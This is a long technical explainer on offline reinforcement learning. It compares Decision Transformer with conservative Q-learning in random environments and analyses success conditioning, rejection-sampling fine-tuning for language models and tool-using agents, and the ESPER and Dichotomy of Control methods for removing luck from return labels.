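Recent tests of Decision Transformer against conservative Q-learning (CQL) range from predictable tasks to very random ones. In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) compared the methods on a four-legged walking robot. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) used three other walking robots and a robot arm. In *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026) varied the randomness in a simulated mobile phone network and a lunar landing game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds a pricing task.

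In the table, a score of 100 means expert play or the best possible result. The scores for the walking robots and the robot arm are averages over several datasets or tasks.

| Task | Randomness after the start | Decision Transformer | CQL | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, reward at every step | None added | 97 | 105 | Caunhye and Jeewa |
| Four-legged robot, success or failure only | None added | 99 | 97 | Caunhye and Jeewa |
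| Three walking robots, reward at the end | None added | 75 | 41 | Omori and colleagues |
| Robot arm, success or failure only | None added | 86 | 30 | Omori and colleagues |
| Lunar landing | None | 90 | 101 | Helson and colleagues |
| Lunar landing | Wind | 84 | 97 | Helson and colleagues |
| Phone network | Users move within small areas | 95 | 95 | Helson and colleagues |
| Phone network | Users roam freely | 82 | 85 | Helson and colleagues |
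| Phone network | Users roam and signals fade | 48 | 94 | Helson and colleagues |
| Pricing | Demand in every period | 96 | 93 | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* |
| Connect Four | Opponent's mistakes | 80 | 61 | Paster and colleagues |
| 2048 | New tiles | 57 | 70 | Paster and colleagues |

On the walking robots, CQL led when the reward came at every step, and Decision Transformer led when it came only at the end. In earlier tests that Omori and colleagues cite, Decision Transformer led on the robot arm with either kind of reward. But they question whether late rewards are a reason to use Decision Transformer. A small network that imitated the best episodes scored 78 on their walking robots and 89 on the robot arm, and trained in about a third of the time.

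The amount of data also matters. In a task with a simulated hand and a pen, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that Decision Transformer beat the value-based methods when trained on 25 human demonstrations, but the value-based methods recovered with 5,000 expert episodes.

The phone network is the clearest test of randomness. The agent controls three base stations by adjusting how strong a user's signal must be before a station accepts the connection. When the five users roamed freely, both methods performed worse. Returns varied so much over the 30 test episodes (a standard deviation of about 50) that the 3-point gap between the methods could easily be chance. Helson and colleagues then added random signal fading, which disturbs the rewards, and the gap grew to 46 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

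Half of the training episodes in this test came from an expert controller and half from a mediocre one. With roaming users, the mediocre controller sometimes beat the expert by luck. When Helson and colleagues removed half of the expert episodes, Decision Transformer's score fell from 82 to 60, while CQL's fell only from 85 to 81. When they removed half of the mediocre episodes instead, Decision Transformer's score did not change. Helson and colleagues suggest that with too few expert examples, Decision Transformer learns from lucky mediocre ones.

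The pricing result seems to contradict this. A shop has 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock, and demand is random in every period. At the shop's usual price in the second-busiest of four demand levels, even the most likely number of sales occurs only a third of the time. The theorem gives no guarantee here, yet Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the best possible average and a simpler return-conditioned network earned 97.0%. Both beat CQL.

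But the log came from a pricing policy that was already close to optimal. Imitating it without any return label earned 96.8%, so the label made almost no difference. When the log came from a policy that set 90% of its prices at random, leaving the return out worked better. Plain imitation still earned at least 95% and CQL about 92%, but both return-conditioned agents fell to 86%.

CQL does not always perform best in tasks where chance matters, and Connect Four is one example. A return-conditioned agent's high score in such a task is hard to interpret without knowing how good the policy that collected the data was. Measuring how well plain imitation scores is a simple way to find out.

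### Checks before training

With a simulator, or a real system that can be reset, the most direct check is to replay a logged episode's actions from its starting state a hundred times and record the returns. For the delivery robot, the canal trip would return 6 every time, while a bridge trip that once returned 10 would return 10 about half the time and 0 otherwise. The highest-scoring episodes are the most important to replay, because a high target will select them. If their replays average much less than the original returns, luck probably contributed.

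Two mistakes can make a random task look deterministic. One is to leave the simulator's random seed unchanged, so that it produces the same chance events each time. The other is to restore things the agent can't see. If the simulator puts the drawbridge back where it was, the outcome won't vary between runs, even though it is random given what the robot can observe. In Helson and colleagues' lunar lander, for example, the simulator draws a wind pattern at the start of each episode and everything after that follows from it, but the lander does not observe the pattern.

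Replaying recorded actions can also overstate the effect of luck. A walking robot that repeats fixed actions may fall after a slight push, whereas a controller that reacts to the push would recover. If the old controller is still available, running it repeatedly from the same start gives a more accurate estimate of that effect.

Replays also give a rough estimate of ε, as the share of steps with an unusual result. If none of n steps has an unusual result, ε is probably below 3/n, at least for the states and actions tested. Confirming the figure of one in 2,200 from the 10-step example would take about 6,600 steps without an unusual result.

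Without a simulator, one can look for pairs of nearly identical states in the log where the controller took the same action, and compare what followed. Barsainyan and colleagues' classification of randomness works as a checklist for the causes:

- The system sometimes carries out a different action from the one chosen.
- Outside events interfere.
- The environment changes over time, so that older episodes no longer apply.
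- The observations contain the relevant facts, but in a form that is hard to extract, such as raw pixels.
- The observations leave out something important.

The variance in what happens next comes partly from true randomness and partly from facts that the observation doesn't reveal. A builder can reduce the second part. If adding a sensor reading or the last few observations makes the next state much more predictable, some of the apparent randomness came from missing information.

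Checking coverage only requires counting. For each kind of starting state, the builder can find the share of episodes with a return close to the intended target and note which controllers produced them. If the replays agree but hardly any complete episode reached the target, the builder should consider a value-based method, because the problem is then coverage or stitching rather than luck.

Training a plain imitation model on the same log is a useful check that takes little extra work. If the return-conditioned agent can't beat the imitation model, the return label isn't helping.

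## Training only on the attempts that succeeded

Many designers run an agent many times, keep the attempts that met a yes-or-no criterion, and train the agent to imitate those, without using a numerical target. This is called *success conditioning*. It is now routine for language models, where it is usually called rejection sampling with fine-tuning. Luck misleads RCSL, which also conditions on realised outcomes, but Russo proved that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, however random the environment is. The proof, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the strongest defence so far of conditioning on realised outcomes.

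### The formula with only two outcomes

Give every success a return of 1 and every failure a return of 0. For a request of 1, the Bayes formula behind RCSL becomes β(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s). The average of a set of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so P(success | s, a) is the expected return Q(s, a), and P(success | s) is V(s). The success-conditioned policy, written π₊, is therefore

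π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

An action's average return affects what the agent learns when there are only two possible returns, but not when there are many. An action that often fails leaves few successes to imitate, so its failures influence training even though the designer has discarded them.

We can apply the formula to a milder version of the earlier example in which the old controller rarely chose the good action. The task is a *bandit*, a single choice between "arms", like the levers of slot machines. One arm succeeds 90% of the time, but the old controller chose it only 10% of the time. The rest of the time it chose the other arm, which succeeds 10% of the time. Its success rate was therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Each arm produced half of the successes, so an agent that imitates them chooses each arm half the time and succeeds at a rate of 0.50. If this agent then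 makes new attempts and imitates its own successes, its success rate rises to 0.82.

| Policy | Use of the good arm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 10% | 0.18 |
| After one round | 50% | 0.50 |
| After two rounds | 90% | 0.82 |
| After three rounds | 98.8% | 0.89 |
| Best possible | 100% | 0.90 |

Critics and defenders of the method agree on these numbers. Yang and colleagues tested several methods on this bandit, using a log of 1,000 pulls. The agent that imitated successes was indifferent between the arms, as the formula predicts, while their own method found the good one. Such a log contains about 100 pulls of the good arm and 900 of the other, with about 90 successes from each, so comparing the two success rates would be enough to identify the good arm. Defenders can reply that imitating successes nearly tripled the success rate without estimating a value.

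An agent that can make new attempts closes most of the remaining gap in two rounds. With a fixed log, filtering a second time gives the same half-and-half policy, so the critics are right that the method wastes information in that case.

### Why the success rate cannot fall

Suppose the agent uses π₊ for one decision and then goes back to the old policy. Its chance of success is the average of Q under the new probabilities:

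Σ π₊(a | s) × Q(s, a) = Σ β(a | s) × Q(s, a)² / V(s) = V(s) + Var(Q) / V(s).

Here Var(Q) is the variance of Q across the actions that the old policy takes in state s. A variance is never negative, so the switch can't make the agent do worse. The same is true at every later decision, so an agent that always uses π₊ does at least as well as the old policy from every state. The argument still holds when the environment is random, because Q already averages over that randomness.

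Dividing the gain by V(s) gives the relative gain, Var(Q) / V(s)², which Russo calls the *action-influence*. It is large when the old policy's choices made a big difference to success. It is zero when the old policy always did the same thing, or when everything it did worked equally well.

The same number is also the *chi-squared divergence* between the new and old policies, which measures how far the policy moves. It is the average, under the old policy, of (π₊/β − 1)². In the bandit, the good arm's probability rises by a factor of 5 and the other arm's falls by a factor of 0.556, so the divergence is 0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × 0.444² = 1.78. The action-influence is also 0.0576 / 0.18² = 1.78, and the success rate rises by 178%.

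This three-way equality holds for a single decision. Over a whole episode the gain can be larger, because the later decisions improve too. In Douglas and colleagues' game of diamonds and hearts, random players win 37.5% of their games and players who imitate the winners win 66.7%. That is a relative gain of 0.78, although the action-influence of the first move is only 0.11.

Russo's main theorem shows that success conditioning is a *trust-region* method. Such methods maximise the estimated improvement while limiting how far the policy may move, because an estimate based on the old policy's data becomes unreliable for a very different policy. Two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, work on this principle and require the user to choose the limit. Success conditioning exactly solves a problem of the same type, with movement measured by the chi-squared divergence, averaged over the states that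 successful episodes visit. The user doesn't choose the limit in this case, because it equals the action-influence, averaged in the same way.

Chi-squared divergence increases much more when a policy adopts a rare action than when it drops one. Abandoning an arm that the old policy used 10% of the time gives a divergence of 0.11, while moving to it entirely gives 9. The limit in the bandit is 1.78, so the agent can't switch fully to the good arm in one round. Rarer actions are harder still to adopt. With a limit of 1, an action that the old policy took once in 10,000 times can reach a probability of about 1%. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of the distance between policies, the same limit would allow about 16%.

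This caution can leave the policy almost unchanged. In Russo's example, one arm succeeds 49.5% of the time, the other 50.5%, and the old policy uses them equally. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. The designer can detect this failure before using the new policy by measuring how little it changed, though Russo leaves open how well this check works in large training runs. The guarantee also covers only the exact π₊. A network that copies it badly, or trains on too few successes, can still do worse than the old policy.

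### How many rounds it takes

Each round multiplies the odds between two arms by the ratio of their success rates. In the first bandit the ratio is 9, so the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1 to 9:1. For the nearly equal arms the ratio is about 1.02, and the agent needs about 110 rounds before it uses the better arm 90% of the time.

Russo asked whether repeated rounds always end at the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that for a broad class of tasks they end at the best policy among those that use only actions the first policy already took. The restriction is needed because an action with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever its Q. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, had already proved convergence for an older algorithm that multiplies action probabilities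 by Q in the same way. Brun and Sun added explicit limits on the number of rounds. For a bandit, the number grows with the logarithm of the precision required. For longer tasks, their limit grows like a power of the precision, and the power can be arbitrarily large. That is a worst case, but they call the method slow compared with standard algorithms, and suggest that its slowness makes it more stable.

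In practice, designers often pool the successes from all rounds. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent whose designers retrain the original model at each round on everything verified so far, to keep the training from drifting. In the bandit, if each round has the same number of attempts, pooling lowers the success rate after two rounds from 0.82 to 0.74, because the first round's half-and-half successes dilute the second round's. CUA-Master's designers turn to reinforcement learning once the agent's performance levels off.

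### Turning a return into a success

The guarantee is about the chance of success, so it helps a user only if success is defined as what the user cares about. When the outcome is a number, someone has to decide which values count as success.

Russo describes a way to do this that keeps the guarantee. The method rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then randomly labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. Each label stays fixed once drawn. The chance of success under any policy then equals its expected rescaled return, so everything proved about success rates also holds for average returns. Russo calls these labels *faithful*.

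Designers more often use *return thresholding*, which counts an episode as a success if its return exceeds some level. One version keeps the best 10% of episodes. The delivery robot's log, where canal trips return 6 and bridge trips return 10 or 0, shows what each choice does.

| What counts as a success | Canal trips that succeed | Bridge trips that succeed | Use of the canal after training | Average return |
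|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Old controller) | – | – | 50% | 5.50 |
| Faithful label, probability = return/10 | 60% | 50% | 55% | 5.55 |
| Return of at least 6 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 5.67 |
| Return above 6 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 5.00 |

The faithful label is safe but weak. The lower threshold does better because it separates the two routes more sharply, but the higher one makes the robot perform worse than the coin toss.

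Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. In a given state, the gain from conditioning on a stand-in criterion, divided by the gain from faithful labels, equals the square root of the ratio of the two action-influences times the correlation between the two sets of advantages. Both gains are measured on the true objective. For the threshold of at least 6, the square root is 3.67 and the correlation is 1, so the gain is 3.67 times as large as with faithful labels. For a return above 6, the square root is 11 but the correlation is −1, because the criterion favours the wrong route. Conditioning on it therefore causes a loss 11 times as large as the gain from faithful labels.

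A larger example has 100 arms. Ninety-nine average 0.5 but are volatile, with most returns near 0 or 1. One special arm averages 0.9 and rarely strays far from it. The old policy picks arms uniformly at random. With a threshold of 0.8, the special arm passes about 92% of the time and the others about 30%, so its share of the pulls rises from 1% to 3%, against 1.8% with faithful labels. With a threshold of 0.99, the special arm passes only 1.5% of the time and the others about 7%, so the agent pulls the volatile arms more often. Its average return falls only slightly, from about 0.504 to 0.501, because all the volatile arms average 0.5. If they averaged 0.1 and still reached 0.99 as often, the same threshold would select them just as strongly.

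This is why the guarantee doesn't solve RCSL's problem. In the gambling game, getting the top payout of 5 is also a success criterion. Conditioning on it makes the agent win that payout more often than the old policy did, but the agent loses money on average.

Faithful labels barely distinguish two routes when the full range of returns is much wider than the difference between the routes' average returns. Suppose the robot loses 1,000 points when the drawbridge is raised. The labels reflect that loss. After rescaling, the canal succeeds 99.6% of the time and the bridge 50%, and the robot takes the canal two times in three. Now suppose the bridge returns only 10 or 0, but a rare accident elsewhere in the task stretches the scale to −1,000. The canal then succeeds 99.6% of the time and the bridge 99.5%, so the robot learns almost nothing about which route to choose.

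### One goal or many

The proof also assumes a single criterion that never changes. Upside-down reinforcement learning has many criteria, one for each command, and also learns from episodes that failed to do what the user requested. Repeated rounds of this training can move an agent away from the best policy.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time, and the user requests each goal equally often. The best policy always takes the action that matches the requested goal, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

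Suppose training starts from that best policy. When the agent aims for the first goal and lands on the second by chance, the algorithm files the episode as an example of how to reach the second. As a result, 40% of the examples for each goal show the wrong action. The retrained agent copies them and takes the matching action only 60% of the time, so its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Further rounds leave it there. An agent that starts from random actions rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and also stops. ("Diverge" in the title refers to this failure to reach the optimum; no quantity grows without limit.)

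The paper extends the result to any task where, one step before the end, two goals need different actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. In such a task the algorithm can't settle on the best policy, even with unlimited data.

The designer can fix the example by keeping only the episodes that reached the goal the user had requested. An agent that starts from the best policy then stays there, because every kept episode shows the matching action. If the agent starts with random actions, the odds of the matching action grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, and the success rate climbs towards 0.60. In their 2025 paper, Štrupl and colleagues show that, with this filter, upside-down reinforcement learning becomes the algorithm they had proved convergent in 2021. Learning is slower, however, because the agent learns nothing from an episode that missed its goal.

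The same paper shows that the usual preference for high-return episodes can help or harm. If returns are only 0 or 1, the store of episodes fills up with successes, and training resembles success conditioning. But if high returns are rare and attempts at them often end badly, the preference steers the agent away from moderate returns that it could get reliably.

Eysenbach and colleagues explain the failure by splitting each round of training into two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour over all the goals it was pursuing. The second reweights that average by Q for each goal, which is the same improvement that Russo analyses. The second step always improves on the average, but if different goals need different actions in the same state, the averaging can lose more than the reweighting regains. In one of their examples, a round of training lowers the reward by about 13%.

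They train a second model to imitate all the actions in the data, whatever the goal, and divide the first model's probabilities by the second's. The resulting ratio is proportional to Q, and the agent uses it to reweight its earlier policy for each goal. In a small navigation task with two goals, one requested nine times as often as the other, the corrected version learned good routes to both, while ordinary training never learned a good route to the less requested goal.

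On five standard goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved results by a median of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suspect that the standard tasks are accidentally easy because the data for those tasks cover actions and goals almost evenly. A designer with one overriding goal doesn't need the correction if the agent pursues only that goal while it collects data, because there are no other goals to average over.

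So the positive and negative theorems don't conflict. Russo compares, on one criterion, an agent with the policy that produced its data. Eysenbach and colleagues and Štrupl and colleagues compare an agent's performance on each command before and after a round that mixed in data from other commands.

Russo's setting also requires that the old policy based its actions only on information the new agent can see. In Ortega and colleagues' box example, where the expert knew more than the agent, imitating the successes lowers the success rate from 100% to 50%.

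### Language models

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next *token*, a word or a piece of one. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the environment has no randomness. In rejection sampling with fine-tuning, the designer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps those that pass a check (such as a correct final answer), and trains the model on them. Because the environment isn't random, none of these answers passed because of a lucky transition.

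Russo quantifies the benefit by bounding how far a trained model's success rate can differ from that of the exact π₊. If the model's prediction loss on successful episodes exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, the difference is at most √(MΔ/2). M is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the agent visits a state to how often the successful episodes did. (The paper's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses it as given here.) When transitions are deterministic, M is 1, and an excess loss of 0.02 changes the success rate by at most 0.1. When transitions are random, M can be large. If the agent reaches some state in half of its episodes but only 1% of the successful ones include it, M is at least 50, and the bound is at least seven times looser than in the deterministic case.

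M equals 1 for a single plain-text prompt, but it can exceed 1 across a training set because the model succeeds on some prompts more often than on others. Suppose it solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. With equal numbers of attempts, 90% of the kept answers are for the easy prompt, and M is 5. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that the model may need a great many samples to produce one valid answer to a very hard prompt. A designer can compensate by making more attempts at hard prompts. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains an agent to use a computer, adjusts the number of attempts at each task to the agent's current success rate on it.

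*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a second theoretical defence of the practice, based on work by Qin and Springenberg, by showing that training on successes maximises a lower bound on the success rate. The success rate of a new policy can be written as an average over the old policy's successes, each weighted by the ratio u of new to old probability. Replacing u with 1 + log u, which is never larger, gives the bound. Since u and 1 + log u are equal only when u is 1, the bound is tight for the old policy and loosens as the new one moves away from it. In the bandit, the bound is highest for the half-and-half policy, π₊. The bound guarantees this policy a success rate of at least 0.27, while its true rate is 0.50. Russo's account describes the same policy but gives its exact performance.

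Training only on successes also works well on reasoning tasks. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, was competitive with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms that also learn from wrong ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives one reason why training only on correct answers is stable. A model can keep lowering the probability of a bad answer indefinitely, so an objective that rewards this has no upper limit, and training can go badly wrong. Removing the bad answers avoids this problem because the objective then has an upper limit.

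A model that reasons badly may still pass the check by guessing the right answer, and training on that example encourages the same bad reasoning on similar questions, where the guess will be wrong. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical tasks, therefore favours questions on which the retained attempts agree about the answer, and has another model score the reasoning. A correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning, much as a return above a threshold doesn't guarantee a good average.

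### Agents that use tools or talk to people

When a model searches the web, runs programs or talks to a customer, some of the text comes from outside the model. Search results and customer replies depend on things the model can't control or see, so transitions are random again. The guarantee still holds, because Russo's proof allows random transitions, but M is no longer 1. Favourable transitions are also more common in the kept episodes than they are in reality.

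Suppose an agent books appointments and can either confirm the date with the customer or skip this step. Confirming succeeds 90% of the time and skipping 60%, because the other 40% of customers want a different date. The old agent skipped the step in 90% of its calls. Six out of seven successful calls therefore lack a confirmation, and training a new agent to imitate them raises the success rate only from 63% to 64%. If calls with a wrong date almost always failed, the successful calls also contain almost no examples of handling a wrong date, which the new agent will have to do in about a third of its calls.

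Designers can at least avoid training the model to predict lucky tool outputs. *ActICL* (2026) trains an agent on its own successful runs but leaves the tool outputs out of the training loss. The agent still reads the outputs, so it learns which actions to take after them without learning to expect the ones that happened to come with success.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes filtering whole runs as now standard for such agents. *Marathoner* (2026) reports 40,820 successful runs, collected from 53,000 tasks by running the same teacher model in three different sets of software. A run counted as successful only if it passed every unit test.

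*daVinci-Agency* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the filter matters. It fine-tuned the same model on agent runs with and without rejection sampling, then tested both versions on five benchmarks, including a simulation of a shop's customer service.

| Model | Average score | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.405 | – |
| Fine-tuned on unfiltered runs | 0.205 | 0.568 |
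| Fine-tuned on successful runs | 0.421 | 0.632 |

Imitating all the attempts halved the original model's average score, while imitating only the successful ones raised it by just 0.016. The filter therefore helped here mostly by preventing the large drop. The small gain fits Russo's description of the method as cautious, but we can't tell from this comparison how many of the kept attempts succeeded by luck.

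A yes-or-no label for a long run is also coarse. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* examined 20 runs by hand and found that even in the failed ones, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. It uses a second model to mark which steps are worth imitating. *EvoCUA* found a good deal of noise in successful runs and uses a judge model to remove redundant steps. Both corrections depend on the model doing the judging, which may mistake a lucky step for a good one if it knows how the run ended.

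*WEFT* (2026) divides a long tool-use job into smaller tasks and checks each one. When the agent fails a task, the software restores the conversation and the database to their state before the attempt and retries the task a limited number of times. This preserves earlier progress, but it selects for luck just as filtering whole runs does. A risky step that works one time in five enters the training data as soon as it works once. Replaying the step from its saved state would show whether it had succeeded by luck, but this would take many attempts, whereas the current method needs only one success.

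## Removing luck from the condition

Success conditioning is safe when the criterion is what the user wants. An agent that takes numerical targets needs another safeguard, a label that depends on what the old controller did and not on its luck. In 2022, Paster and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each developed a method for learning such labels from the log. Both methods rely on the same condition, which determines whether an agent can achieve what a label represents.

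### Which labels an agent can reproduce

Let z be any label that one can compute from a complete episode, such as its return or the average return of similar episodes. After training on unlimited data with these labels, an agent takes action a with probability P(a | history, z), where the history is everything it has seen and done so far in the episode. Paster and colleagues proved that the agent reliably achieves z exactly when

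P(next state | history, action, z) = P(next state | history, action)

for every history and action that occur in the log with that label. Someone who already knows the history and the action then learns nothing about the environment's next move from the label. For the delivery robot, a return of 10 breaks this rule, because it reveals that the drawbridge was down. The label "took the bridge" satisfies it. The drawbridge was down in half of the trips with that label, and it will be down on half of the robot's future trips too.

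The proof uses the earlier split of an episode's probability into action probabilities, which the agent copies, and next-state probabilities, which the environment supplies. If the rule holds, both match the probabilities in the log for episodes labelled z, so the agent produces the same mix of episodes as the log contains under that label. All of the agent's episodes therefore have label z.

The converse depends on reading "reliably" strictly, to mean that the agent reproduces the same mix of episodes. The next-state probabilities must then match. But an agent can sometimes get the right label every time from a different mix. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into room A or room B, and each room has a button that pays 1. The old controller pressed the button 90% of the time in room A and 10% of the time in room B. A return of 1 is then strong evidence of room A, which breaks the rule. An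 agent asked for 1 still presses the button in both rooms and always gets 1. The first half of the theorem, that a label satisfying the rule is safe, is the useful half for a designer.

The theorem assumes that the label occurs in the log, that the model fits the log's probabilities exactly, and that the environment behaves as it did in the log. The last assumption excludes cases like Ortega and colleagues' box example, where the expert knew more than the agent.

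The agent also needs a memory. In the first version of the theorem, the agent saw only the current state, and Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. In it, an episode has two steps, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each, and the environment is deterministic. All four possible episodes are equally common in the log, and the label records whether the two choices matched. An agent without memory, asked for a match, picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step and fails half the time. The current version of the paper solves this by conditioning on the history, so the agent knows its first choice and can match it.

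An agent without memory also gets the average right. If every 1 earns a point, the matching episodes earn 0 or 2 and average 1. The agent without memory earns 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, which also averages 1. Yang and colleagues proved that the averages match whenever rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action, and the label carries no extra information about either. A builder who cares only about the average can therefore use a network that sees one state at a time.

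Russo attributes the same failures to a mismatch between the success criterion and the objective that the evaluator measures. A designer can use the independence rule to check whether an agent will deliver what the label stands for, and Russo's analysis to check whether it will improve on its data. In the bandit with the rarely used good arm, the label "success" breaks the independence rule, yet an agent that imitates the successes still does much better than the old controller.

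### Learning groups of episodes

When an episode consists of one choice, the right groups are obvious. In a long episode nobody can list the possible behaviours by hand. ESPER, the method that Paster and colleagues proposed, learns the groups in the first of three phases, using three models:

- A clustering model reads a complete episode and assigns it to a group z.
- An action model predicts each action from the state and the group.
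- A transition model predicts each next state from the state, the action and the group.

The transition model minimises its own prediction loss, −log p(s′ | s, a, z). The clustering model and the action model together minimise

−log p(a | s, z) + β log p(s′ | s, a, z),

where β is a weight that the designer chooses. The first term favours groups that reveal how the agent behaved. The second term is the transition model's loss with its sign reversed, so the clustering model does better when the transition model does worse. Training of this kind, in which one network's loss is another's gain, goes by the name *adversarial*. If the groups contain information about luck, the transition model's predictions improve and the clustering model's loss rises.

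The gambling game, with its three equally common actions, shows how the two terms work together. Suppose the next state shows whether a bet won, and β is 1. The average losses for four ways of grouping the episodes, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| What the groups are based on | Action loss | Transition model's loss | Clustering loss (first minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single group) | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
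| The return | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| The action and its result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The action alone | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 |

Putting everything in a single group satisfies the independence rule perfectly, because the group contains no information about luck. But an agent trained on it would only imitate the old controller, and the action loss penalises this grouping. Grouping by return is also penalised, because it lets the transition model predict the outcome of every bet without error. Grouping by action alone gives the lowest loss, and it is the grouping the designer wants.

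In the second phase, another network f learns to predict the return from the group by minimising the squared error (R − f(z))². The best such prediction is the group's average return, so the three groups get −5, −2.5 and 1. The third phase is ordinary RCSL with f(z) as the label. The policy minimises −log π(a | s, f(z)), and the user later supplies a target as before. A target of 1 now selects the safe action every time, because no bet has that label. A target of 5 matches no label, so the agent's behaviour depends on how its network extrapolates. Paster and colleagues shade such targets on their project page to mark them as outside ESPER's training range.

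ESPER found groups that corresponded to winning and losing behaviour in Connect Four, and groups that separated random from expert play in 2048. One policy in the Connect Four training data always played in the rightmost column. If it won whenever the opponent overlooked that column, 20% of the time, and lost otherwise, its games would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Its lucky wins would then be labelled −0.6, so a request for 1 would no longer select them.

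### Results for ESPER

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and conservative Q-learning on these three tasks.

| Task | Steps of training data | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 100,000 | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 1 million | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 5 million | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER scored highest or tied for highest on every task. Its achieved returns also matched the requested ones more closely than the return-conditioned agent's did. In the gambling game, ESPER could achieve any average return that the data supported.

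The results table gives Decision Transformer a score of 0.8 in Connect Four, but the paper's text says that the return-conditioned agent reaches at most 0.2. An appendix reports 0.24 for a return-conditioned agent built on a plain network instead of a transformer. Most likely the text describes the plain-network agent and the table describes the transformer, although the paper does not say so. If so, ESPER's advantage in this game is about 0.2 over Decision Transformer and about 0.75 over the plain-network agent. The smaller figure is the fairer one to quote for Decision Transformer.

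*ACT* (2023) retested Decision Transformer and ESPER on 2048 and confirmed that Decision Transformer settled on a poor policy while ESPER resisted the effect of luck. Its own agent, which conditions on estimated advantages, reached the 128 tile in every game, so ESPER's score of 0.81 reflects a limit of the method rather than of the data or the game.

### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues named their method Dichotomy of Control (DoC) after the Stoic distinction between what one can and cannot control. DoC conditions the policy on a *code* z, a list of 128 numbers, instead of a return. An encoder, q(z | τ), produces the code by summarising a stretch of the episode τ. In most of the experiments, the stretch covered the next 20 steps. The policy learns to predict each action from the history, the state and the code.

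An unrestricted encoder could record lucky events in the code. DoC therefore imposes two constraints at every step:

- MI(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0
- MI(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent. The second constraint is ESPER's rule in different notation, and the first extends that rule to rewards.

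A code can violate these constraints even if it describes only actions. In a variant of the two-room example, pressing the button gives a reward of 1 in room A and −1 in room B. The old controller still pressed it 90% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, and the code records whether it did. Nine in ten presses happened in room A, so the episodes with a press average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but an agent conditioned on the code for a press presses in both rooms and averages 0.

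The constraint on the next state excludes this code, because a press is evidence of room A. The constraint does permit a code that gives a rule for both rooms, such as "press in A but not in B". No single episode shows what the controller would have done in the other room, so the encoder has to fill in that half of the rule at random, in the proportions found in the log. Each rule then occurs equally often with either room. The best rule averages 0.5, which is the most any policy can get.

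### The contrastive loss

With long histories, nobody can calculate the mutual information directly from a log. DoC estimates it with a *contrastive* loss, which measures how well a network can tell real outcomes from random ones. A scoring function f receives the history, the action and the code, together with a reward and next state. Some of these outcomes are the real ones, and others are random draws from the log. The function learns to maximise

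f(real outcome) − log E[e^f(random outcome)],

where E averages over the random draws. If the code contains information about the outcome, f can use it to score higher. The encoder and the policy minimise the policy's prediction loss plus β times this score, so the encoder learns to keep out anything that helps f without helping the policy. Yang and colleagues used a β of 1 throughout.

In the gambling game, the best possible score for the small bet averages 0.55 if the code contains only the bet. If the code also contains the result, it rises to 1.24. The difference is 0.69, or log 2, which is the mutual information between the code and the result of an even bet.

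### Choosing a code when the agent runs

A user cannot type in a list of 128 numbers, so DoC trains two more components. A *prior*, p(z | s₀), learns which codes occur after a given starting state, and a value function, V(z), learns the average return of episodes with each code. At the start of an episode, the software samples many codes from the prior, computes V for each, and gives the policy the code with the highest value. Training the prior does not alter the encoder, so this training cannot remove useful information from the code.

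DoC therefore selects for the highest expected return by default. Someone who wants a particular result, such as the game designer who needs a medium-strength opponent, could instead choose the code whose V is closest to the target.

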